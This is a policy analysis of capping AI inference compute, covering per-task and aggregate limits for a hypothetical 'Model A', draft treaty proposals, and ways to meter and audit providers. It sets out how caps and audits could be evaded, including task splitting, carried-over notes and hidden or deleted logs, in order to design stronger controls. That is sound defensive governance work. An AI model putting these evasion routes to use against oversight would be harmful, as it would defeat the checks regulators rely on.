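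AISI's *More compute, more capability* relates token budgets to human working time, which helps in judging what a cap would allow. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a job that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour's job, and billions on a week's job. Variation around this trend is large, and AISI has checked the trend only for hacking and software. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete hacking tasks that represent about 2 hours of human work 80% of the time. With 50 million tokens, they could do the same for tasks of about 14 hours. Lyptus Research found a similar effect with GPT-5.3 Codex, whose task length rose from 3.1 hours at 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours at 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

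A cap also limits how far extra inference can substitute for training. On a science test in Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match what models trained with 10^25 FLOP achieved with 111,300. That is 14 times as many, although he reports 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times. The ratio in computation is probably smaller, because models with less training tend to have fewer parameters and so use less computation per token. He found models from every period whose performance plateaued as they used more tokens, but on most of the tests the newer models could use more tokens before plateauing.

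### Choosing a number for Model A

To set a cap, a regulator can decide what chance of a given harm it will tolerate, measure a model's success rate at several token budgets, and find the budget at which the chance becomes too high. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Suppose Model A shows these rates in tests of network attacks. If success rises evenly with the logarithm of the budget, as AISI found, each tenfold increase adds about 18 percentage points, and the rate would reach 10% at 3.8 million tokens. A regulator that accepts a 10% chance might round down to 3 million, where the rate is about 8%.

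The tests need enough repetitions to support such a figure. AISI's researchers usually ran each task five times. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all five runs 59% of the time, so five failures are weak evidence that the rate is lower. It takes 29 failures in a row to rule out a 10% rate with 95% confidence.

Splitting compute across repeated attempts badly weakens the cap's effect. AISI and Irregular use a measure called cost per success, which here is the number of tokens used across all attempts divided by the number of attempts that succeed. It falls as the budget per attempt grows, because very short runs rarely succeed, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong failed attempts. Someone who can restart freely would choose the budget that minimizes it. For Model A, if every attempt uses its whole budget, that budget is about 2.9 million tokens, almost exactly the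 cap. An attacker would use about 37 million tokens per success in runs of 3 million, compared with 167 million in runs of 50 million.

So a 3-million-token cap does not hinder an attacker if the permit holder counts his attempts separately. He might even learn from the cap the cheapest way to work. At the prices AISI paid, 37 million tokens would probably cost well under $100. A cap that still worked when an attacker split a task into separate attempts would have to be nearer 1 million tokens, where the straight line reaches zero. The regulator would need to test Model A at that level instead of relying on the line.

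The regulator should compare any proposed cap with ordinary use. Anthropic advises developers to record how many tokens each task in a representative sample uses and to start from the 99th percentile, the level that only one task in a hundred exceeds. The regulator could use the same record to work out how many legitimate tasks a cap would stop. The few tasks stopped by a cap at that percentile are likely to be among the most valuable.

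### Ways around the cap

Splitting a job does the customer little harm and can improve the result. Liu and colleagues gave agents 100 million tokens for a packing puzzle. Keeping the best result from three parallel sessions beat running one long session by 264 Elo points, which means a better solution in about 82% of comparisons. Ten short sessions did worse than three.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that splitting work across several runs does not help if each run is too short. Ten runs beat one only when the total reached about 9 million tokens on FrontierMath and about 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro, or roughly 1 to 2 million tokens per run. A cap on each run below that range would therefore still hinder a customer who split the work.

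When a customer splits a job to avoid the cap, the job shows up as a cluster of tasks that end just under the cap and have similar instructions or the same target. The permit holder can count these tasks together, but to find them it has to compare customers' content, which reduces their privacy. It will also group innocent tasks together, since 500 engineers at a bank may all be changing the same program. If a customer divides a job between two providers, neither can see the whole job.

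Customers can also carry notes from one task to the next. AISI's tests depend on a version of this, in which the model writes a summary when the history passes 130,000 tokens and continues from it. A customer could paste the same kind of summary into a new task. The gain from notes can be substantial. On one machine-learning problem, Wang and colleagues' teams of ten averaged 79.0 points, while the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1 in the same working time.

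A task that opens with a long progress report, or with files that another task wrote, is a sign that someone has split one task into several to avoid the cap. To prevent this, the new task could inherit the old task's computation count. That would burden anyone with a long-running project, because a month of ordinary work on one program could use up the allowance. Letting old counts expire would reduce that burden, but it would also let an evader avoid the cap by waiting between tasks.

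As methods improve, a fixed cap limits capability less, even if everyone complies with it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that a score of about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million, with a newer model, that December. Folkerts and colleagues report that with 10 million tokens on The Last Ones, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. AISI later found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on its longest short-form hacking tasks with 2.5 million tokens.

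A regulator can detect this drift by repeating a fixed set of tests at the cap, and can lower the cap when the success rate rises. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so running 71 tasks five times each would cost only around $3,550. The greater burden falls on legitimate customers, whose allowance shrinks, although better methods also let them do the same work with fewer tokens.

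Finally, a developer can train a model to give short answers to problems that used to need long reasoning, as in the loop that Ord described for AlphaGo Zero. A sign of this is that the retrained model uses thousands of tokens to solve problems that took its predecessor millions. A permit can treat every retrained version as a new model with no allowance until the holder has tested it, but that delays routine updates, including security fixes. If the new version can do the dangerous task in a short answer, no practical token limit will prevent it, and the authority has to restrict the model or its training instead.

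### The cost to long legitimate work

A cap of 3 million tokens would allow roughly an hour of skilled human work, and customers already use agents for much longer jobs. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* benchmark, models rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, a job that Epoch AI estimates would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. One run on another program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The benchmark now allows 10 billion tokens per attempt, over 3,000 times the cap.

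A cap would also hurt mathematicians. One of Wang and colleagues' tasks was to put a body of mathematics into a form that a computer can check. The best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100, and the best of ten teams scored 54.8. Both setups used 1,200 agent-hours.

A single fixed cap cannot prevent the harm without also blocking legitimate work. AISI estimates that the attack in The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A cap low enough to prevent that would also stop most software jobs of a week or more. On medical questions, extra computation barely improves the answers, so a cap would take almost nothing away from users but would also prevent no harm. Extra computation seems to help most on tasks where a model can check its own work, including hacking as well as programming and mathematics.

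A cap that varies by field could be generous for mathematics and strict for hacking. The holder would have to classify every task, and it may not be able to tell whether a user is looking for flaws in their own software or someone else's. A cap that varies by user needs less guesswork. The holder checks who the customer is and grants a larger allowance for a named project, much as the "trusted partners" list of June 2026 did for access to Mythos 5. This favours large organisations with lawyers over a lone mathematician, and anyone who steals an account gets its allowance.

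In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord points out that someone who wants help with only a few tasks, such as obtaining a biological weapon, can afford a great deal of inference on each. The very large allowances therefore deserve the closest checks. A low default, with larger allowances for named projects, keeps them few enough to check by hand. For Model A, this seems better than a single limit or a list of fields.

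### A clause for Model A

The figures below come from the invented test results above.

1. The holder shall not let Model A use more than 3 million tokens on one task, except under paragraph 5.
2. The count includes every token that the model reads or writes at each step, including reasoning, tool results and earlier text that the software sends again.
3. A task is all work within any 30 days that the holder knows, or should know, serves the same result for the same customer or for customers acting together. It includes parallel attempts, sub-agents and later requests that use notes, files or outputs from that work. The holder's own staff count as customers.
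4. At the limit, the holder shall send the model no further requests for that task. A new message, session or account does not reset the count.
5. The holder may allow up to 1 billion tokens for a named project after verifying the customer's identity and the purpose. Before any project that tests the security of a computer system, the holder shall obtain the system owner's written consent.
6. The holder shall repeat the authority's tests every six months, and before it releases a retrained version or a new scaffold. If success at the limit exceeds 10%, the holder shall lower the limit until it does not.

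Most disputes would be about "should know" in paragraph 3. Those words require a holder to look for linked tasks, since it could otherwise avoid the duty by never looking. The authority should publish the signs it expects the holder to check.

The 30-day window is a compromise with customers who work on one program all year. An attacker who made one full attempt a month, each with an 8% chance of success, would have about a 57% chance of succeeding within ten months if the target's owner had not fixed the weakness by then. A 90-day window would allow only four attempts in that time and reduce the chance to about 29%, but a customer with a long project would have to make 3 million tokens last three months or apply for an extension.

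## Capping total inference

The per-task cap in the clause for Model A does not limit the number of tasks. A million customers could each start a 3-million-token task at the same time, and the developer could start thousands of unrelated research tasks. An aggregate cap limits how many copies of the model can work at once and how fast they can work. A copy here means one stream of work, such as a conversation or an agent, even if many streams share the same chips.

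The number of copies matters for misuse because 100,000 copies can attack 100,000 networks at the same time. It also matters within the developer's own laboratory, where a company can use copies of its best model to work on designing the next one, which then does the same work better. These copies have no outside customers, so a cap on commercial service alone would miss them.

### Aguirre's two limits

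The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes an aggregate cap in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay. He wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Every jurisdiction that hosts AI systems would set two limits, which it could adjust later:

- a limit on all the computation behind any one output of a model, initially 10^27 FLOP
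- a "hard limit on the compute rate of AI model outputs", initially 10^20 FLOP per second

The limit of 10^27 FLOP covers more than training. Under the definitions in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, it includes every computation that could have affected the output. If the model worked from earlier AI outputs, the computation that produced them also counts, back to the point where a person significantly changed the input. If Model A ran at 10^20 FLOP per second without such human input, it would reach the limit in about 115 days.

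The rate is the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. For a model that runs steadily, Aguirre approximates it as the total speed of the cluster (the linked group of chips) that runs the model. For a busy service, the two can differ greatly. One conversation with Model A at 50 tokens per second uses 10^13 FLOP per second. Ten million such conversations at once reach the limit if the cluster's speed counts, but each is far below it if conversations are treated as separate series of outputs.

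The chapter also describes the limit as applying to an "AI system (of connected neural networks and other software)". On that reading, agents that exchange notes would count as one system, but conversations with unrelated users would not. This probably fits Aguirre's aim of stopping a single very powerful system, but it would not limit a company's total inference, because the company could run any number of separate systems.

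Aguirre also uses the limits in a scheme of five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4. Within the lower four, a system's tier depends on how many of three properties it has strongly: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with all three is in RT-3. Its developer would need government approval of a safety plan before training it, and would have to guarantee limits on the risk of major harm before deploying it. RT-4 is for any model that "also exceeds" either computation limit. The scheme prohibits training or deploying such a model until countries agree to raise the limit. The word "also" may exempt a fast but narrow system, such as a weather model, from RT-4, but it would still break the general limit.

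Companies would have to report the computation of any model that runs faster than 10^18 FLOP per second, a hundredth of the rate limit. A cluster capable of that speed would need regular permission to continue computing from a remote "governor", by default the seller of its chips. Developers who stayed at a tenth or less of each limit could avoid strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not at fault.

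### Converting the rate into copies of Model A

The number of copies that a rate limit allows is the limit divided by the computation that one copy uses per second:

copies = FLOP per second ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second for each copy)

Model A uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a cap of 10^20 FLOP per second allows at most 5 × 10^8 tokens per second. That is enough to run ten million copies at 50 tokens per second each, or one million at 500. At this rate, inference uses as much computation in 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours, as the model's entire training.

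AISI estimates that an agent uses billions of tokens on a job that takes a skilled person a week. If one billion were enough, the limit would allow about 43,000 such jobs a day, the work of about 300,000 people. The estimate applies only to software and hacking, but no AI developer has a research staff close to that size. For a model like Model A, Aguirre's limit would therefore do little to slow research inside the laboratory.

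Real throughput is lower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. They must fetch the model's parameters from memory to write each token. Suppose each of Model A's active parameters takes one byte, and the model runs on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can do about 10^15 FLOP per second and fetch 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Together they need nearly 4 milliseconds to fetch the parameters, so a single copy can write at most about 270 tokens per second, which uses less than 1% of the chips' arithmetic speed.

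Operators therefore process many requests together, so one fetch serves them all. In this example, arithmetic replaces memory access as the bottleneck at about 150 simultaneous requests. But each request's earlier text takes up memory, so longer documents leave room for fewer requests. Chips are also used less fully when they wait for one another and when demand drops at night.

Copies also read text, and reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. If the chips average a quarter of their rated speed, and copies read three tokens for every one they write, the number of copies falls from ten million to 625,000. A permit must therefore specify whether it limits the chips' rated speed or the operations they perform. At a quarter of rated speed, a limit on operations performed would let the holder use four times as many chips as the same limit on rated speed.

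### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to be catastrophic. In November 2025 its technical governance team published a draft treaty with no cap on total inference. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would:

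- ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP
- ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP
- monitor training above 10^22 FLOP, which would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors
- require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days

A developer could not train Model A under the agreement because it needs ten times the permitted computation. But if Model A already existed when the agreement took effect, its operator could keep running it in a monitored facility with no fixed limit on inference. The operator could give it at most 10^23 FLOP of further training, or 1% of the original amount.

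The draft does let the coalition's technical body restrict chip speeds, but only "in order to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training" or other banned work. The body could also restrict the connections between chips. Training needs much faster connections than inference, so chips joined by slow cables can run a large model but cannot practically train one.

Scher and colleagues want to stop training before a dangerous model exists, because controls on inference "would require more invasive measures". They consider it much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They also judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much.

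However, they accept that governments would have to control inference as well if a trained model could cause catastrophic harm or automate much of AI development. Their judgement of existing models is more than a year old. Since then, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview have completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. By the draft's reasoning, a version written today might need to cap inference for some of the models it would leave running.

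The 16-chip threshold makes sense for training. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated 8-bit speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The threshold is much looser for inference, because sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could run up to 1,600 copies of Model A without monitoring. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place or networked to work together, but copies that do unrelated jobs can run in separate buildings without a network.

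The draft handles differences in numerical precision better than Aguirre's proposal does. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP per second with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, but a B200 is close to ten times as fast as an H100 only if the count includes coarser 4-bit operations. In 16-bit arithmetic, it is only a little more than twice as fast. Scher and colleagues would count either the 16-bit equivalent or all operations in the format used, whichever is higher, so a company could not lower its total by switching formats.

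### Other proposals that limit speed

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or ways to verify them. Only two, Aguirre's and *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, set a strict limit on processing speed. *A Narrow Path* sets its limit at 10^19 FLOP per second and requires a licence from 10^17.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a licensing blueprint from a campaign group, would require a "compute licence" for any cloud provider or data centre that ran faster than the same lower figure. Holders would have to track their hardware and check customers' identities, but the blueprint sets no limit on how much inference they run. A separate licence covers applications built on an approved model, which would be approved automatically unless they significantly raise the model's capabilities. A regulator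 could decide that a large increase in inference does this.

The table converts each speed into the largest number of copies of Model A, at 50 tokens per second.

| FLOP per second | What happens above this speed | H100 chips | Copies of Model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10^16 | The cluster must be in a monitored facility (Scher and colleagues) | 16 | 1,600 |
| 10^17 | The data centre needs a licence (ControlAI) | 100 | 10,000 |
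| 10^18 | Reporting and remote permission begin (Keep the Future Human) | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 10^19 | Prohibited (*A Narrow Path*) | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 10^20 | Prohibited (Keep the Future Human) | 100,000 | 10 million |

### System, company, site or country

A cap on each system is based on Aguirre's concern about connected agents, but the permit holder could split one system into several and have staff carry results between them. An inspector would then have to decide which agents count as one system, much as a per-task cap would require deciding which linked tasks count as one task.

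A cap on each site is easier to inspect but does not match how developers use data centres. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of six sites, two of them owned by SpaceXAI. One of the SpaceXAI sites, Colossus 2, has three listed users. Under a site cap, a developer could spread its work over more sites, while companies sharing a site would compete for one allowance.

A national cap suits a treaty because the parties to a treaty are countries. Each government would have to divide its share among companies, and could favour some of them. Aguirre concedes that at the national level his scheme "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation". He still thinks it is safer than governments merging with the leading AI companies, which would nationalise the AI itself.

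The company is the best party for a permit to cap, because it already holds the licence and decides how to divide its computation between customers and its own research. The cap must also cover subsidiaries and any cloud provider that runs the model for the company. The cap cannot cover a model whose weights are already public, since anyone with enough chips can run a copy. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using such models.

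### Peak rate or yearly total

Running at 10^20 FLOP per second for a year takes about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP. If a permit capped only that yearly total, the holder could use it all in five weeks by running ten times as fast, with up to 100 million copies of Model A. A company racing to finish its next model, or an attacker who had taken over the service, would want such a burst.

A peak limit prevents bursts but wastes capacity when demand is low. If a service's average demand is 40% of its peak, it can supply only 40% of the tokens that an equivalent yearly total would allow. A peak limit also needs an averaging period, because use changes from one second to the next. The holder could run at ten times the limit for six minutes with a one-hour average, or for almost two and a half hours with a one-day average. An hourly limit with a monthly total would prevent long bursts and limit total work.

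### Exemptions for medicine and safety research

In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could allow larger training runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, although the United States or China could veto them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier draft from If Anyone Builds It, instead requires a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council. Inspectors can examine a training run's code and data before it starts, but during inference the same model can serve a hospital one minute and the developer's own researchers the next, so the holder could easily mislabel its use.

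Medical advice hardly needs an exemption. In AISI's tests, models' scores on medical questions levelled off within 16,000 tokens. Ten million consultations of that length a day would require an average of 3.7 × 10^17 FLOP per second with Model A, or 0.4% of Aguirre's limit. Drug research might need far more compute.

Whether to exempt safety research is a harder question. Anthropic and other developers hope to use AI to automate alignment research, which aims to make models behave as intended, and a tight cap on internal use would slow that work. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments should rely on such plans, because early systems may not be capable or trustworthy enough. An inspector would also struggle to tell alignment research from work to make models more capable. A fixed extra allowance for a named project, with outside review, would limit the damage if the permit holder mislabels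 its work.

### What the cap would cost

Ordinary chat would fit easily under Aguirre's limit. A hundred million users who each use 10,000 tokens a day need an average of 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP per second from Model A, about 2% of the limit. Agents need much more compute. If each user ran one agent for an hour a day, the service would need an average of 4.2 million copies running at once. That is 42% of the theoretical maximum, but almost seven times the 625,000 copies in the more realistic example.

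The limit would also leave expensive hardware idle if it applied to a company's total chip speed. Epoch AI estimated that Meta's Prometheus data centre had the equivalent of about 760,000 H100s in May 2026, more than seven times the limit. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Scher and colleagues accept that even their own plan, which leaves existing models running, would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that governments negotiating limits would expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial, lasting increase in economic growth. Governments would give up some of that growth for as long as a cap lasted.

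Aguirre replies that only a few large companies would face the requirements, and that governments could raise the limits once they knew how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies the cap's drawbacks. Their argument depends on the risk estimate and on whether the cap would reduce the risk.

An aggregate cap does little against harms that need only a little inference. A 100-million-token network attack takes Model A 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or a fifth of a second at Aguirre's limit. Generating a trillion tokens to train a student model takes 33 minutes at the same limit, so the cap would not stop distillation either. The cap is more useful against harms that need many copies running for a long time, such as automated AI research or attacks on thousands of targets.

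### Capping chips instead

A government could cap chip production instead of inference. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the MIRI draft and one other include production caps. The MIRI draft's council could limit yearly production to replacements for ageing chips and modest growth for approved uses. This is practical because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three firms make the high-speed memory. Inspectors could count new chips without looking at anyone's prompts or defining inference.

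But a production cap would take effect slowly, because chips last for several years and many already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. If each were as fast as an H100, they could run 200 systems at Aguirre's limit, or up to two billion copies of Model A. Some chips could also be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million might remain unaccounted for, and that satellites may miss sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s. Such a site could run up to a million copies of Model A.

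A cap on chips would also hold back weather forecasting and medical research that use the same hardware. It would not stop a developer from switching chips overnight from serving customers to its own research. Only an inference cap with a separate limit for internal use addresses that. The two caps work best together, because limiting chip production makes it harder to build up hidden capacity that inference meters would not record.

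Scher and colleagues also considered destroying existing chips. A country that broke the agreement would then have to rebuild its chip industry first, which would give other countries more time to respond. They decided that the extra time was not clearly worth losing the benefits of existing AI, provided that inspectors could track the chips and verify their use.

### Changing the limit

Like a per-task cap, a fixed aggregate limit weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the computation needed per job falls at the same rate, a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second will allow nine times as much work after two years. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limits to compensate, or raise them if developers could prove their systems safe.

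In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the training limits immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the parties would review the whole agreement every three years. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when limits could safely be relaxed. He warns that developers who expect a limit to expire could spend the time preparing to expand. A permit can reduce that incentive by keeping the limit in force until the authority gives reasons to change it.

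### A clause for Model A

The limits below would let Model A serve the hundred million chat users in the earlier example, with some room for growth. The monthly total equals the model's training computation, about 1.7 times what those users need. The clause on internal use is based on 2,000 staff who each run five copies at once. At 50 tokens per second each, those 10,000 copies use 10^17 FLOP per second.

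1. The holder shall not run Model A at more than 10^19 FLOP per second, averaged over any hour, or use more than 10^25 FLOP on its inference in any 30 days.
2. Within these limits, the holder shall not use more than 10^17 FLOP per second, averaged over any hour, for its own research, development or other internal work.
3. The count includes all tokens that Model A reads or writes, at every site, whether the holder, an affiliate or a cloud provider acting for the holder runs it. It includes discarded answers.
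4. The holder shall count at least 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token, even if a smaller or faster version of Model A uses less.
5. Outputs produced during training count as internal work unless the holder uses them only to adjust a model's parameters and counts them towards its training limit.
6. The authority may grant up to 10^17 FLOP per second of extra internal use to a named safety or medical project for up to 12 months, after an outside review.
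7. The authority shall review the limits every six months. It may lower them immediately for up to 30 days if it finds a serious risk, and for longer after a hearing.

Paragraph 4 stops the holder from multiplying the number of copies by shrinking the model. Without it, the holder could run ten times as many copies of a version with 10 billion active parameters under the same limit. Under paragraph 4, the holder would lose some of the savings from a more efficient design, but it could ask for a higher limit at the next review.

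Paragraph 2 is the strictest part of the clause, at 1% of the hourly limit. A developer would probably try to avoid it by setting up a separate company to do its research and treating that company as a customer. The word "affiliate" in paragraph 3 brings the new company's use into the total, but the permit should also state that an affiliate's research counts as internal work.

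## Metering inference and checking the meter

The limits on Model A depend on its operator's own counts. A regulator could start with the token counts providers keep for billing, but it would need a way to verify them.

### What a regulator could read today

Customers' software reaches a model through an API, an interface for sending requests and receiving answers. According to Ansari, each answer from Anthropic's API comes with separate counts of input tokens, output tokens, reasoning tokens, and text that the server stored or reread. OpenAI and Google return similar records. OpenAI shows customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, but it reports how many tokens the reasoning took. With separate counts, a regulator can apply whichever counting rule the permit uses.

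Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* lets a customer total its tokens by minute, hour or day and split them by model, region and API key (the password a program uses). New figures usually appear within five minutes. Each customer sees only its own use, so a regulator would need the same report covering all customers.

The region and account fields give only a rough indication of where a request ran and who made it. The region field records where the provider routes a request, which does not prove where the chips are. For newer Claude models, it has only two values, "us" and "global". The account field identifies an organisation, which may have thousands of staff, and one person can open several accounts.

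Providers also publish rate limits, which cap how fast one customer can use a model. The table gives the standard limits for two leading models in late 2026, as listed in Anthropic's *Rate limits* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Customer tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.x | Start | 4,000 | 500,000 input, 100,000 output |
| Claude Fable 5.x | Build | 10,000 | 1.5 million input, 300,000 output |
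| Claude Fable 5.x | Scale | 13,000 | 4 million input, 800,000 output |
| GPT-6 Astra | Build | 5,000 | 1 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | Launch | 10,000 | 4 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | Grow | 15,000 | 40 million |

Anthropic and OpenAI count usage differently. Anthropic leaves out input that the server rereads from storage, so a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens could process 10 million if 80% of them came from storage. OpenAI counts each request as the larger of its estimated length and the longest answer the customer allowed. It also has a separate limit for work that can wait, which lets a customer in the Grow tier queue up to 15 billion input tokens.

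These limits are too loose to enforce the caps on Model A. At 40 million tokens a minute, a customer would use up the 3-million-token task allowance in less than five seconds. If Model A's operator offered the same limit, 75 customers using all of it would reach the hourly cap of 10^19 FLOP per second. A regulator therefore has to measure actual use.

### Ansari's survey of twenty mechanisms

Ansari's September 2026 paper is the broadest survey of tools for governing inference. He defined twenty mechanisms, of which six monitor what a system does, seven verify the monitoring and seven enforce limits. He then searched the May 2026 documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon for products that provide them, and rated each mechanism on a four-point scale.

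| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider sells the underlying technology | 15 | Token counts, account identity, rate limits |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs 2 to 3 years of integration | 2 | Attestation by secure hardware |
| Requires R&D | Key parts are missing; 5 to 10 years | 2 | Cryptographic proof of inference |
| Speculative | No working version | 1 | Power measurement for each request |

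The top rating means only that a commercial basis exists, which falls well short of showing that a regulator could rely on it. The fifteen also include features of little use for metering, such as citations to the web pages a model has read.

Ansari next assessed how well each mechanism would work against developers, deployers (companies or states that run a model), users, and people who retrain a model, each at three levels of capability. Thirteen mechanisms were adequate against a user with few resources, but none was adequate against a state-level deployer. Only secure hardware, signed records of tool calls, and rate limits were even partly effective against a state-level deployer, which can run the model on its own machines, where it controls the logs and filters.

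A permit holder is also a deployer, usually a much weaker one than a state. Ansari gives 60 ratings for deployers, of which 11 are "adequate", and none of those 11 is for token counting. A provider's token counts can therefore reveal overuse by a customer, but a regulator cannot rely on them to reveal overuse by the provider itself.

The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked the readiness of seven mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. That gives an agreement score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect, or 0.53 by a method that treats every disagreement as equally serious. Nobody re-rated the findings about deployers. Ansari also searched the companies' documents by keyword instead of reading them in full. The finding about states still seems reliable, because it follows from who controls the machines.

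### Audits and test requests

An auditor can add up the request records and check whether the total matches the operator's report, its invoices and its customers' own figures. An operator that leaves the same requests out of all its records could still pass this check, so the auditor also needs evidence that the operator does not control.

Test requests provide some evidence of whether an operator's log is complete. The auditor opens accounts under ordinary names, sends requests, and later looks for them in the log. If the operator omits 1% of requests at random, 299 test requests give a 95% chance that at least one is missing from the log. The method fails if the operator recognises the test accounts and logs all their requests.

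*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test of reported token counts. The auditor sends prompts one at a time and updates the evidence after each answer. The paper assumes a provider that overstates its token count to charge more, for instance by claiming to have split the same text into smaller pieces. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) addresses the same problem for hidden reasoning, which customers pay for but cannot count. It calls for auditors to judge whether the reported number is plausible for the question and answer.

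An operator under a cap on inference compute gains by understating its use. If it bills by the token, it must either give up revenue or keep a second set of figures for the regulator, which an auditor can compare with its billing records. Flat-price subscriptions and the operator's own research don't produce per-token bills, so the auditor can't check them this way.

### Recomputing a sample of the work

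An auditor with access to the model can also repeat some of the model's work. A language model usually picks each token by a random draw, and a starting number called a seed determines the draws. In the procedure described in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), the auditor runs the same model with the recorded seed and settings, then counts how many tokens differ from the log. Checking is much faster than generating the text again token by token, because the model can process every position of a finished text in one pass.

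Tiny rounding differences between runs can occasionally change a token even when the provider is honest. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that allows for this and adds no work for the provider, because the output tokens are the evidence. A random sample is enough to find a systematic fault, such as running a cheaper version of the model. Another test in the paper compares compressed traces of the model's internal calculations, which the provider has to record while the model runs. With two output tokens, this test almost perfectly identified models running at reduced, 4-bit precision.

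The operator must not be able to change its records once it knows which ones the auditor will check. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for networks of computers whose owners do not trust one another, prevents this by requiring the operator to publish a short code calculated from all its records before a random draw picks the sample. Any record changed after the code is published would no longer match it.

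Recomputation can prove that the logged work is genuine, but not that the log is complete. If an operator deletes nine in ten requests before publishing the code, every record in the sample will still match. Recomputation is better at catching an operator that shortens records, for instance by cutting out the reasoning, because the model would often give a different answer without it.

The auditor also needs the full text of each sampled request and a trusted copy of the model, which the operator will not want to leave its building. Recomputation is still a research method, and Ansari's twenty mechanisms do not include it.

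### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area in which even the machine's owner should not be able to alter a running program. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a statement of which program it is running, and an outsider can check the signature. If the program included a token counter, the operator could not change the counter without changing the signed statement.

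Nvidia offers this technology on its H100 and B200 chips, and Google rents out machines that have it. But none of the four providers Ansari studied offered it through its model API. He attributes this to product decisions and expects that adapting it would take two to three years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that such protection is unlikely to withstand every state. Attestation also covers only the chips that take part, so the operator could run unreported work on others.

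A cryptographic proof would depend less on trust in the hardware. The operator would prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that producing such a proof for a large language model takes minutes per request. It proposes a check that takes less computation, in which the operator ties each part of the calculation to a short code and an auditor tests a few parts. Like recomputation, these proofs cannot detect requests that the operator never discloses.

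### Cloud records, chips and power

If the operator rents its chips, the cloud company has records of how many it used and for how long. The cloud company is a separate business with its own reasons to bill accurately. Its records can show how much capacity the operator had, but usually not how many tokens it produced. Even when customers buy a model through a cloud company, that company may not manage their rate limits. On Claude Platform on AWS, for example, Anthropic manages them.

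Sometimes the host keeps a second log. According to Ansari, Google stores prompts and answers for 60 days when customers use Claude Mythos, Claude Fable or recent Opus models on its platform, regardless of Anthropic's retention rules. A regulator could compare the two companies' records for the same requests.

Inspectors can count the chips that an operator owns and measure the electricity they use. The UN board describes power meters that detect tampering and report remotely, along with monitors for the traffic between chips. These devices can show that the chips are busy but not what they are computing. Ansari rates power measurement "speculative" as a way to measure each request separately. Checking total use requires only a meter for the whole building, which he notes data centres already have.

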